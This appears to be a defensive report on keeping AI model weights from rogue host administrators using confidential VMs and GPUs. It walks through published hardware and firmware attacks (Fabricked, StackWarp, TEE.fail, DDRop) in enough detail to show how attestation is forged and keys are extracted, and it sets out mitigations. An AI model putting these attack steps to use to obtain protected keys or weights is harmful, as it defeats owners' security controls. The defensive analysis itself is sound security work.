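In 2026, NVIDIA published *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture for model developers who want to run their models on a customer's premises without giving the customer the weights. The example owner can use the same components to keep the weights from its own host administrators.

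#### Choosing the right mode

NVIDIA offers three ways to deploy confidential computing. The one it promotes to AI developers, Confidential Bare Metal, does not protect the model from a rogue administrator employed by the model's owner. The owner controls a dedicated host and all its software, which keeps an outside infrastructure provider away from the model, but NVIDIA says that the "host software and administrators remain trusted".

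The other two modes isolate the model from the host's software. One uses ordinary confidential VMs, and the reference architecture for self-hosted virtual machines uses this mode. The other uses confidential containers, which NVIDIA runs inside small virtual machines of their own.

#### The components

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists ten components. The last column below assigns them to the staff of the example facility:

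| Component | Job on the example server | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with SEV-SNP or TDX | Runs and isolates the confidential VM | Host administrators |
| GPUs with confidential mode | Hold 125 gigabytes of weights each and run the model | Host administrators |
| Platform firmware | Starts the server securely and sets up memory encryption and device isolation | Host administrators, using versions the release policy accepts |
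| Host operating system | Manages the hardware and network | Host administrators |
| Launch software | Starts the VM and assigns all eight GPUs to it | Host administrators, except for the VM's firmware |
| Confidential VM image | Contains a locked-down Ubuntu system, the inference server and the attestation program | Image signer, after review |
| Attestation verifier | Checks the processor, GPUs, firmware and VM image | Key-release administrators |
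| Key broker or key-management service | Releases the model key if the checks succeed | Key-release administrators, with two-person approval |
| Encrypted model store | Holds the encrypted 1-terabyte model | Host administrators |
| Inference endpoint | Accepts prompts over HTTPS from approved callers | Serving engineers |

Host administrators still run about half of the system, but they never need the unencrypted model. They start the VM with approved launch settings, including the kernel's boot parameters and the assigned devices. Key release then works as it does without GPUs, except that the VM's evidence must also cover all eight GPUs.

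Administrators also need a way to find out why a server keeps crashing, since a memory dump no longer helps. NVIDIA wants each component to report the type of error, the request number, the policy version and the component that failed. These reports must not contain prompts, responses, keys or model data. If a launch fails, the error message should name the missing or unsupported setting, and if a key request is refused, the message should give the reason.

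The published example validation uses the RTX PRO 6000, which has no NVLink, so an owner with eight B200s would still have to test whether the GPUs, their NVLink connections and the attestation software work together.

### What if the model needs several servers?

The example model fits on one server only if each GPU has more than 125 gigabytes of memory. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 640 gigabytes in total, so the model would need two servers. The GPUs in one server would then have to exchange intermediate results with those in the other over a network.

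Large AI clusters usually use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. This makes sense, because it would give a network card controlled by the host access to protected GPU memory.

The data would have to take a longer route:

1. The first GPU encrypts the results and places them in its staging buffer.
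2. The first confidential VM decrypts them, encrypts them again for the network and sends them to the second VM.
3. The second VM decrypts them, then encrypts them for its own GPU.
4. The second GPU decrypts them and continues the calculation.

Each transfer involves three encryptions and three decryptions, and a large model may need many transfers for each piece of an answer. The owner also has to make sure the two VMs attest each other. If the inference software sends its network traffic unencrypted, as is common inside a data centre, the host administrator can read the intermediate results even though both VMs and all the GPUs are working correctly.

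Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of connections between accelerators out of their design, so owners of multi-server models can't rely on it to protect those connections. The easiest solution is to keep each copy of the model inside one protected group of GPUs. At 125 gigabytes per GPU, a 72-GPU Rubin rack could hold 9 terabytes of weights without using the network outside the rack. If the model is too large for one group, the owner needs encrypted networking between VMs or a newer design that NVIDIA explicitly supports.

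### What if the GPU has no confidential mode?

An owner with older GPUs could still attach them to a confidential VM, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as bridging the TEE to the accelerator. Hardware features in the processor or hypervisor could restrict access to the GPU, or the owner could treat the whole VM, including the GPU, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels to the GPU unencrypted, and that it needs other protections such as memory encryption and disabled debugging on the GPU.

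The weakness is more serious if the attacker is the host administrator. With SEV-SNP or TDX, an ordinary GPU can't read the VM's private pages or decrypt data from a staging buffer. The driver therefore has to put unencrypted weights and prompts in shared memory, where the administrator can read them.

A host administrator could then:

- copy the weights from shared memory as they load, 125 gigabytes for each GPU;
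- read every prompt on its way to the GPU and every answer on its way back;
- change the data in transit, since nothing checks it for tampering;
- read the GPU's memory over the PCIe bus or with debugging tools.

The processor's attestation report would still be genuine, because the processor would have started the approved VM correctly. A key service that checked only this report would release the key, and the VM would load the model onto an unprotected GPU. The release policy must therefore also require a valid report from every GPU. If an administrator then swapped one of the eight GPUs for an older one, the server would not get the key.

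## Can an administrator break in with software alone?

An administrator can break in if the server runs firmware with a known flaw. Researchers with root on the host have read the memory of confidential VMs, changed what programs inside them did and forged attestation reports, even though AMD and Intel promise to keep out someone with that access. The vendors have released fixes for most of these flaws but do not promise to close every side channel.

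The attacker in these cases can change all the software on the host without touching the hardware. This includes the start-up firmware, which the attacker can install remotely through the baseboard management controller.

### Attacks on the page-ownership table

When the server starts, the security processor sets up SEV-SNP's reverse map table, which records who owns each memory page. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that prevents this.

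An AMD server processor consists of several chips in one package, connected by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. This interconnect sends each request to memory or to a device according to routing rules, some of which are set by the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD doesn't trust that firmware, since whoever runs the server can replace it, so the security processor has to check the rules before it turns on SEV-SNP.

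The check was incomplete because the security processor did not confirm that the firmware had locked the rules. The interconnect also applied the rules for devices to the security processor's own writes to memory. The researchers used malicious firmware and a modified host operating system to divert the writes that set up the table. SEV-SNP appeared to start normally, but the table was uninitialised and the hypervisor could change its entries.

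The researchers used this in two ways:

- They turned on debug mode for a VM that had already passed attestation. The host could then have any of the VM's memory decrypted. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the VM could not detect it.
- They started an altered image and replaced its measurement with that of an approved one. Attestation succeeded every time.

The second result would do more damage in the example facility. A key service that checked only the measurement would send the data key to the administrator's own program, which could decrypt the whole model.

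AMD's advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), rates the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) 5.9 out of 10 for severity. The score includes a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers could read the VM's memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) list both integrity and confidentiality as compromised. AMD's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes covers the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which use Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 cores. An owner who read only the description might leave older servers unpatched.

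Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which would make Fabricked much harder for an employee to carry out. Schlüter and colleagues note that this protection is separate from SEV-SNP and that cloud providers often have custom motherboards. The example owner can buy servers that enforce signatures, but should test the enforcement on delivery because the attestation report does not cover it.

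Researchers had already shown, in an attack called RMPocalypse, that the host could change the table while the security processor was still initialising it. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, rates the flaw (CVE-2025-0033) 6.0 and lists firmware fixes for Zen 3 to Zen 5.

A third attack, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), made the security processor change settings elsewhere on the chip, which turned off the check that keeps devices out of confidential VMs' memory. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, it again forged attestation and turned on debug mode, in 1 to 25 milliseconds and with a 100% success rate. AMD received the report 54 days after the Fabricked report and assigned it two identifiers, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. An owner should confirm the fix for these separately, since a server with the Fabricked fix may not have it.

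### Attacks on running programs

StackWarp lets an administrator interfere with a program in a confidential VM without reading its memory. A running program uses a part of memory called the stack to hold temporary values and the addresses to return to after each subtask. The stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack.

Many AMD cores run two threads at once (simultaneous multithreading, or SMT), and the threads share some settings. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting that the host can change from one thread while a confidential VM runs on the other. The change moves the VM's stack pointer by a distance the attacker chooses. A program in the VM may then read the wrong value or return to the wrong address.

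The researchers, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, tried four attacks:

| Target | Successful attempts | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signing | 49 of 100 | The private key |
| OpenSSH, a remote login program | 7 of 10 | A login without the password |
| sudo, which grants root access | 16 of 20 | Root, starting from an ordinary account |
| Linux kernel | 10 of 10 | Control of the kernel, starting from an ordinary account |

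In the first three attacks, failed attempts did not crash the VM, so an administrator could keep trying. The kernel attack ran on a laptop processor that does not support SEV, so it is weaker evidence about servers than the other three.

An inference image without remote login or sudo would give the attacker fewer targets, but it may still need a private key to sign messages that prove its identity to users. An administrator who recovered that key would have what the relay attack on attested TLS requires.

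AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw (CVE-2025-29943) at 3.2 (low) on an older version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on a newer one. Both scores are based on a limited loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of a private key. They are therefore a poor guide to how soon the example owner should patch.

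Zhang and colleagues found the underlying fault in Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. But AMD lists the EPYC 7001 and 7002 series, which use Zen 1 and Zen 2, as unaffected, probably because they do not support SEV-SNP.

AMD fixed StackWarp with new microcode, the updatable code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. Turning off SMT also stops the attack. Zhang told The Hacker News that operators should consider temporarily turning it off for VMs with particularly high integrity requirements. The attestation report shows whether a VM's policy allows SMT, so the key service can refuse VMs whose policy does.

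#### Earlier attacks

CacheWarp (CVE-2023-20592, severity 6.5 out of 10) let a malicious host discard a VM's recent writes before they reached main memory, so the program kept using old values. SEV-SNP's ownership checks did not prevent this because the host never wrote to the VM's pages. AMD released a microcode patch for Zen 3 and fixed the flaw on Zen 4.

Heckler and WeSee, two attacks from 2024, used unexpected interrupts. Heckler triggered code in the guest that changed the values in the guest's registers. WeSee forged a notification specific to SEV-SNP, which made the guest's software copy data to or from the host. Zhang and colleagues say that both attacks have since been mitigated. The guest has to be configured to handle hostile interrupts, so the image signer needs to check the guest's configuration as well as the host's firmware.

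### Flaws in the vendors' trusted code

In 2024, Google reported that AMD's processors used weak cryptography to check signatures on microcode. An administrator could load microcode that AMD had not written and undermine the protections that depend on genuine microcode. AMD rated the flaw (CVE-2024-56161) 7.2 out of 10 for severity and listed processors from the EPYC 7001 to the 9005 series as affected. It began releasing fixes in December 2024.

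For TDX, much of the public evidence comes from reviews that Intel carried out with Google and Microsoft:

| Review | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Google, 2025 | 5 | 8.4 (7.9 on the older scale) |

The 2023 review took place before TDX entered production. SecurityWeek reports that Intel fixed nine of the flaws in its code and dealt with the tenth by changing its guidance for firmware developers.

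#### Forged reports through migration

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's central guarantee. One of the three was a design flaw in live migration. The verifier used a VM's attestation data to decide whether to trust its migration VM, but during migration only that same migration VM protected the data.

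A malicious migration VM could therefore give an altered VM the identity of an approved one, even without a second server. The owner's key service would have accepted the resulting report and released the key.

Avoiding migration would not have protected the example owner from this flaw. TDX did not check whether an arriving VM was allowed to migrate, so an attacker could also make the altered VM look like one that had never been allowed to. Intel fixed the design flaw (CVE-2023-47855) and added the missing check in version 1.5.05 of the TDX module.

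#### The 2025 Google review

In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the next round of changes with Intel. The most serious flaw they found, CVE-2025-30513, was also in migration. A host could put a migratable VM into debug mode during the move. According to SecurityWeek, this let an untrusted operator fully compromise TDX's security guarantees. Unlike the 2024 flaw, it worked only on VMs whose owners had allowed migration.

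The review also found 35 lesser bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements. An advisory from Intel (2026) covers the five vulnerabilities Google found and a sixth found by Intel's staff. They affected fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Intel released updates for all six vulnerabilities.

#### Is TDX safer?

Zhang and colleagues looked for an equivalent of StackWarp on a TDX server but found none. Schlüter and colleagues could not test Fabricked's approach on TDX because Intel does not document the relevant checks. They note that Google's reviewers had earlier considered malicious start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness, but complained about missing specifications and source code.

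In a security report, Intel (2026) says that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. Intel is comparing itself with a competitor, and the count depends on how closely people examine each product. AMD has published some of its security processor's source code, which the ETH Zurich researchers used to develop Fabricked. This openness could partly explain AMD's higher count, so the figure is weak evidence that TDX is safer.

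### What can side channels reveal?

Besides repeated ciphertext, a host administrator can watch three side effects of a VM's work:

- **Timing:** The time a memory access takes can show whether the VM recently used the same part of a processor cache.
- **Page access:** The hypervisor can make the VM stop whenever it uses a chosen page. The order of the pages reveals which parts of a program are running.
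- **Performance counters:** These count events such as completed instructions, which can show which of two paths a program took.

ANSSI cites TDXdown, a 2024 attack that extracted information despite Intel's defence against hosts that interrupt a VM after every instruction. It also cites CounterSEVeillance, a 2025 attack that used performance counters against SEV-SNP.

The vendors do not claim to stop any of the three and leave the defence to the guest's software. Zhang and colleagues note that these attacks at least do not alter data.

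#### Side channels and AI models

Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks on neural networks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used repeated ciphertext to leak a model's weights and its users' inputs. Confidential VMs can therefore leak both things the example owner wants to protect.

The attacks relied on watching a neural network's data change in the main processor's memory. In the example facility, the GPUs do most of the calculations, and the weights pass through the VM's main memory only while the service starts. HyperTheft therefore does not show that an administrator could copy the example model this way.

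Prompts are probably more exposed than the weights, because the main processor converts their text into numbers, and the memory it reads while doing so can depend on what the user wrote. Prompts are also much smaller. If a side channel leaked 1 kilobyte per second (an invented rate), a 2-kilobyte prompt would leak in two seconds, while the 1 terabyte of weights would take about 32 years. A 32-byte encryption key would leak in a small fraction of a second, so the owner should focus first on the code that handles the data key.

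HyperTheft and CipherSteal should not work from host software against SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding or against TDX. Schlüter and colleagues also cite two attacks, Relocate+Vote and Heracles, that move encrypted pages to new addresses to get around AMD's address-dependent encryption.

### How long does a known flaw stay open?

The vendor needs time to prepare a fix, the server maker has to include it in an update and the owner has to install it. These are the dates for an EPYC 9004 server:

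| Event | Fabricked | StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told AMD | 3 August 2025 | 24 March 2025 |
| AMD released a fix | 15 December 2025, day 134 | 14 July 2025, day 112 |
| AMD published its advisory | 14 April 2026, day 254 | 15 January 2026, day 297 |

The StackWarp date is for the microcode alone. AMD did not release the full firmware package with the fix until 15 December 2025, so an owner who waited for the package had only a month to install it before the details became public.

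Suppose the example owner's server maker took 60 days to turn AMD's Fabricked fix into an update, and the owner took another 30 days to install it on all 125 servers. The owner would finish on day 224, 30 days before the attack became public. If the server maker took 100 days instead, the owner would finish 10 days after publication.

The review of TDX ran during the second and third quarters of 2025. Intel published its advisory on 10 February 2026, at least four months after the review ended.

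A flaw can exist long before researchers report it. AMD introduced SEV-SNP in March 2021 and released the fix for Fabricked on that first generation of processors in December 2025. If the flaw was there from the start, an attacker who found it could have used it for more than four and a half years.

Schlüter and colleagues point out that server operators have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, because the operators install the fix, but in confidential computing they are also potential attackers. In the example facility, a rogue host administrator may likewise receive an update months before the public announcement, and a skilled one could compare the old and new firmware to work out what changed.

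### Refusing old firmware

A rogue administrator can delay an update or reinstall an older version. The owner can limit the damage by setting a minimum firmware version in the key service's release policy. For this reason, ANSSI recommends checking the version number in attestation reports.

AMD publishes the values to require. In hexadecimal, the minimums for the two flaws are:

| Processors | Security firmware, for Fabricked | Microcode, for StackWarp |
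|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 1D, plus a separate mitigation flag | DE, or 47 for Milan-X models |
| EPYC 9004 | 1C | 56 for Genoa, 51 for Genoa-X, 1B for Bergamo |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 51, or 4E for Turin Dense models |

The check works even though Fabricked can forge attestation. The attack changes the measurement of the VM's software, but the key that signs the report depends on the firmware version. Old firmware should not be able to sign as a newer version, so the key service would reject the report because of its version, even though the measurement is approved.

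Intel says the flaws in its February 2026 advisory affect TDX module versions up to 1.5.20 on most of the listed processors and 2.0.12 on some Xeon 6 models. The entry for one flaw lists 1.5.24 as the first safe version, so an owner using the 1.5 series should require at least that version.

These values soon go out of date. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029* describes a bug from November 2025 that could make a confidential VM use another VM's old memory mappings. A May 2026 bulletin from AMD (2026) listed more flaws and minimum values. Someone on the key-release team has to follow these announcements, because the host administrators have a conflict of interest.

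#### Servers that already have the key

Raising the minimum version, like withdrawing a software image, does not affect a VM that already has the key. This matters less for Fabricked, because the attacker has to restart the server with malicious firmware, which erases the VM's memory. The VM then has to request the key again, and the key service can refuse. StackWarp works on a running VM, so a rogue administrator could leave a vulnerable server running and attack the VM at any time.

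The owner therefore needs a deadline for updating and restarting every server. In the example facility, the key service's log should by then contain 125 new key releases, each with an acceptable version. If it contains only 124, someone outside the host team should find the missing server and shut it down.

The owner should normally raise the minimum accepted version only after this update. But if an attack is already public and easy to repeat, refusing old versions immediately may be worth the loss of capacity.

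### Is ANSSI too pessimistic?

ANSSI distrusts confidential computing under a hostile administrator partly because of the number of known vulnerabilities. Vendors reply that they fix the flaws researchers report. AMD told SecurityWeek that StackWarp patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025, six months before the announcement. Google Cloud had already applied the Fabricked fix when it published its bulletin.

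The vendors have the better argument on flaws they have already fixed, if the owner enforces the fixes. The example owner can do this more easily than many cloud customers because it can set its own update deadlines and shut down a server that misses them.

ANSSI's pessimism is more convincing about flaws not yet reported. Microsoft and Intel examined TDX's live migration closely in 2024, and a year later Google found another way to defeat TDX through the same feature. Researchers also broke AMD's SEV-SNP through the interconnect twice within months. Given that record, an owner should expect further serious flaws in both products.

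The risk also depends on who the attacker is. Specialists found these flaws, often after months of work, but the code for Fabricked and StackWarp is public. A disgruntled administrator who relies on published attacks will probably fail against current firmware and a strict key service. An administrator working for a state may have an attack unknown to AMD and Intel, which a key service cannot block by requiring a minimum firmware version.

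## What if the administrator can touch the server?

A rogue administrator who has root on the host and can open the server can get past both SEV-SNP and TDX, even with the latest firmware. The equipment for one recent attack, TEE.fail, costs under $1,000, and the parts for a newer one, DDRop, cost $159. AMD and Intel have not fixed the underlying weaknesses, because neither company promises protection against physical attacks.

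### What do AMD and Intel exclude?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the TEE.fail attack because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) similarly states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". Responding to two earlier attacks, Intel wrote that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", so it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw.

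When the vendor excludes an attack from its threat model and offers no fix, the owner has fewer options than with a software flaw. Against Fabricked, the owner can install AMD's new firmware and have the key service refuse older versions. Without a fix, the owner has no safe version to require, and a vulnerable server passes as fully up to date.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) points out that these TEEs are designed for data centres where the operator provides physical security. In the example facility, however, the owner wants to keep out the operator's own staff. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) names rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to the racks as possible attackers.

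Attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop require both control of the host's software and access to the hardware, so the risk depends on whether one person has both. Suppose the example facility has four host administrators and four hardware technicians, each with Nevo's assumed 2% chance of being untrustworthy. If every host administrator also has a rack key, there is about an 8% chance that at least one is untrustworthy and could carry out such an attack alone. If the two groups are strictly separate, the attack needs an untrustworthy person in each. The chance of that is about 0.6% if the two are independent, and they would also have to find each other.

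### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Researchers published BadRAM in December 2024 and the other two attacks in autumn 2025:

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Altering the chip that describes a memory module to the processor | Fitting an interposer that redirects memory traffic | Fitting an interposer that only listens |
| Equipment cost | Under $10 | Under $50 | About $1,000 |
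| Result | Forged SEV-SNP attestation and backdoors in protected VMs | Access to readable SGX memory and forged SEV-SNP attestation | Theft of SGX attestation keys |
| Vendor response | AMD released a firmware fix | AMD and Intel called it out of scope | Intel called it out of scope |

BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses refer to the same location in memory, which is called aliasing. An administrator can then access a VM's page through an address that the processor doesn't associate with that VM.

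According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, BadRAM received only a medium severity rating because it was hard to carry out. It affected third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* recommends memory modules that lock the description chip, in addition to the firmware fix. Wilke's *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025) notes that TDX and SGX already checked for aliases when the server started.

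Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer can stay inactive until the server has started. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, says an attacker could gain access through maintenance staff and leave no trace. The researchers told the vendors that a real defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption (The Hacker News, 2025).

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of server memory. On Intel's side, they affected third-generation Xeon processors, which came before TDX. Within a few weeks, however, owners of newer DDR5 servers could no longer dismiss such attacks as irrelevant to them.

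### TEE.fail: reading keys from encrypted memory

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, was the first attack of this kind on DDR5. Chuang and colleagues used it on servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. They built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment and say a computer hobbyist could do the same. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the host's operating system, which a host administrator can do.

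AMD and Intel both encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data again produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover keys for ECDSA, a common method of signing messages.

ECDSA needs a new secret number, k, for every signature. To speed up the arithmetic, the signing program prepares a small table of values and uses each successive piece of k to choose an entry from it. An attacker can't read the entries but can learn to recognise their ciphertexts. If the table has 16 entries, for example, each lookup the attacker recognises reveals four bits of k, and 64 lookups reveal all 256 bits.

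The private key then follows from the signature, which consists of two numbers, r and s:

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here d is the private key, z comes from the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the equation:

d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

One signature is therefore enough, and Chuang and colleagues did extract an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

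#### What the researchers obtained

On an Intel machine, the researchers extracted the processor-specific key, which Intel certifies. The machine had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier would have fully trusted it. With this key, they could approve their own signing keys and use them to sign TDX reports for software that had no hardware protection.

On AMD, they took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because the keys belonged to a program in the VM, not to the security processor that signs attestation reports. It would still be serious for the example owner, since a stolen TLS key would let an administrator impersonate the inference service and collect prompts.

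The AMD server had ciphertext hiding enabled, but this does not protect against an interposer. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that the OpenSSL code was also fully constant-time, the programming style AMD recommends as a defense against side channels. Constant-time code hides which addresses the program uses but does not vary the ciphertext at those addresses.

Chuang and colleagues also recovered a private key from a program on Secret Network, a blockchain system based on SGX, without attacking the attestation keys. This gave them a master key that all the network's validating computers shared. The 125 example servers also share one key, the data key that decrypts the weights. A VM uses a one-time private key to receive it, and that private key would be an obvious target.

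Giving each server its own data key would not protect the weights, because every server holds the same model. Separate TLS keys would be more useful. A thief with one server's key could impersonate only that server, provided that users' software checks which server it has reached. If users' requests are spread evenly over the 125 servers, each server handles 0.8% of them.

Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update. Software could add random data to sensitive values, but The Hacker News says such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. In October 2025, the site reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

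### DDRop: making memory keep old data

DDRop changes the data a VM reads from memory rather than observing it. Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed it in September 2026. Their interposer blocks chosen writes to a memory module, so the module keeps its old contents and the processor later reads them as if they were new.

The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and design development. An attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else with software on the host. The Hacker News reports in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) that the researchers are releasing the board designs and attack code. A rogue administrator would no longer need to invent the attack, but would still need skill to build and use the device.

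The weakness is that memory has no freshness guarantee, so a read can return old data. If DDRop discards the write that removes a user from the list of people allowed to send prompts, the VM keeps accepting that user's prompts, even if its software has no bugs.

#### The results on Intel and AMD

On Intel, De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop against the secure page tables, which only the TDX module can edit. When the module adds a page to these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the module uses old data that the attacker prepared. The attacker's own confidential VM can then reach any address in the server's memory.

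The researchers did two things with this access:

- They turned on debug mode for another confidential VM, copied its readable memory and restored the original settings. The victim kept running and its attestation status did not change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success.
- They started a VM of their own and replaced its measurement with that of an approved one. The processor then signed a valid report for the wrong software.

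De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD, but they claim forged attestation only for Intel. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited. A VM that keeps running on old data can still make wrong decisions, as in the example of the removed user.

The difference is a poor reason to prefer AMD if the owner expects physical attacks. TEE.fail took keys from a current AMD server, and Battering RAM forged SEV-SNP attestation on an older one. AMD and Intel both say that DDRop falls outside their threat models, and a simple software patch isn't feasible.

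#### Does cryptographic integrity help?

TDX uses logical integrity by default. Intel also offers cryptographic integrity on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with P-cores, its faster type of core. Intel says this mode adds protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM.

Cryptographic integrity would stop a DDRop attacker from tampering with another VM, because the attacker's VM uses a different key and can't produce a valid check value for the victim's data. The researchers demonstrated the debug-mode attack only with logical integrity. Cryptographic integrity doesn't stop attackers from changing the measurement of their own VM, because they write with the right key.

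This gap is enough to let an administrator steal the example model. The administrator could start a malicious VM, give it the approved measurement and request the data key. The report would come from a genuine, fully updated processor, so the key service would probably release the key. The administrator could then decrypt the whole terabyte without attacking any VM already running.

Cryptographic integrity is still worth considering to protect users' prompts, which pass through running VMs. It would not stop TEE.fail, because the attacker only observes data and changes nothing that an integrity check could detect.

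### Why does one stolen key endanger other servers?

Each attestation key belongs to one processor, but a thief who copies it can use it on any computer. The electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that reports signed with a stolen key look the same as those from a genuine enclave. The thief can put any software measurement in a forged report, mark debug mode as off and include the key service's latest challenge.

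The stolen key could come from a server outside the example facility. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would also accept a key extracted at home from a second-hand server. A rogue host administrator could use it to obtain the data key without tampering with any of the owner's 125 servers. Someone who forged reports for users' connections could also impersonate any of those servers if users' software didn't check which processor signed them.

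#### Forged NVIDIA attestation

GPU attestation doesn't solve this problem. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's checks by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and did not need to steal a key from a GPU. The programs they ran, including a language-model application, had no TEE protection.

The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The key service relies on the processor's report to know that trustworthy software is using that GPU. An attacker who forges the processor's report can pass the key service's challenge to a real GPU elsewhere and return its report. Putting the same challenge in both reports stops an attacker from reusing an old GPU report, but not from forwarding the challenge.

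### Can the owner accept only its own processors?

The approved-processor list that limits diversion can also help against stolen keys, because the key service rejects reports from processors that aren't on it. Chuang and colleagues recommend this if the owner knows the listed processors are in secure places, and say several blockchain services are introducing such lists. Intel says platform owners can identify which platform certificates they hold. A thief can't change the processor's identity in the certificate without invalidating Intel's signature.

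The results for the example facility would be:

| Attack | Does the list stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief extracts an attestation key from a server outside the facility | Yes | The certificate belongs to a processor that is not on the list |
| An insider extracts an attestation key from one of the 125 servers and forges reports on another computer | No | The certificate belongs to a listed processor |
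| An insider uses DDRop to give a malicious VM the approved measurement | No | A listed processor signs the report |
| An insider extracts the VM's own private key from memory | No | The attack does not need a forged report |

The list helps because it limits an attacker to tampering with one of 125 machines, rather than any suitable server in the world. But the rogue administrator may already work beside those machines and can choose the one colleagues watch least.

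An administrator who can edit the list can defeat it. Suppose a technician extracts a processor's attestation key at home, then reports that another processor has failed and installs the first one as its replacement. If the owner adds whatever identity the technician provides, the stolen key becomes valid. The key-release team should get identities from the supplier and require two people to approve each addition.

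A similar list matching each of the 1,000 GPUs to its server would prevent an attacker from using a GPU outside the facility, unless the attacker could forward the challenge to a listed GPU inside.

If the owner suspects a key theft, it should immediately remove the processor from the list. This blocks further requests from that processor but can't recover a data key the service has already released. If the thief also copied the encrypted weights, re-encrypting the owner's copy with a new key doesn't protect the stolen one.

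### Can the owner detect an interposer?

#### Checks at start-up

A start-up check for aliases can catch BadRAM, but not Battering RAM, which creates its aliases after start-up, or DDRop, which doesn't use aliases. To catch those two, a test would have to look for other signs of an interposer, such as the electrical effect of an extra board, and would preferably be repeated while the server was running. The host administrator can replace the motherboard's firmware, so a component outside the administrator's control would have to run the test. AMD and Intel do not offer such a test in their responses to TEE.fail.

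De Meulemeester and colleagues say that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory connection, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, so a server that performs normally could still contain an interposer.

#### Looking inside

An interposer is a physical object, so someone inspecting a server can find it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel requires at least eight memory modules to turn on TDX, so 125 Intel servers contain at least 1,000 modules. If checking a server took 10 minutes, one person would need about 21 hours to inspect all 125 servers.

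Unannounced inspections would be harder to evade than scheduled ones, because someone can install DDRop in minutes and may be able to remove it in time for a planned check. Someone outside the host and hardware teams should carry them out, and should also inspect the server after every repair. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer or a modified memory module before delivery, so the owner should inspect new servers too.

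#### Watching restarts

The key service could also help detect tampering. Staff normally have to shut down a server before changing its memory, and its confidential VM must then request the data key again. The key service could hold any request that didn't match approved maintenance until an independent person had inspected the server.

This would delay recovery from ordinary crashes. With 125 servers, the example owner could probably manage without one for an hour, but a facility-wide power cut would be harder to handle. The check would also miss a technician who installed the interposer during an approved repair, unless someone inspected the server afterwards.

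### Could better hardware prevent these attacks?

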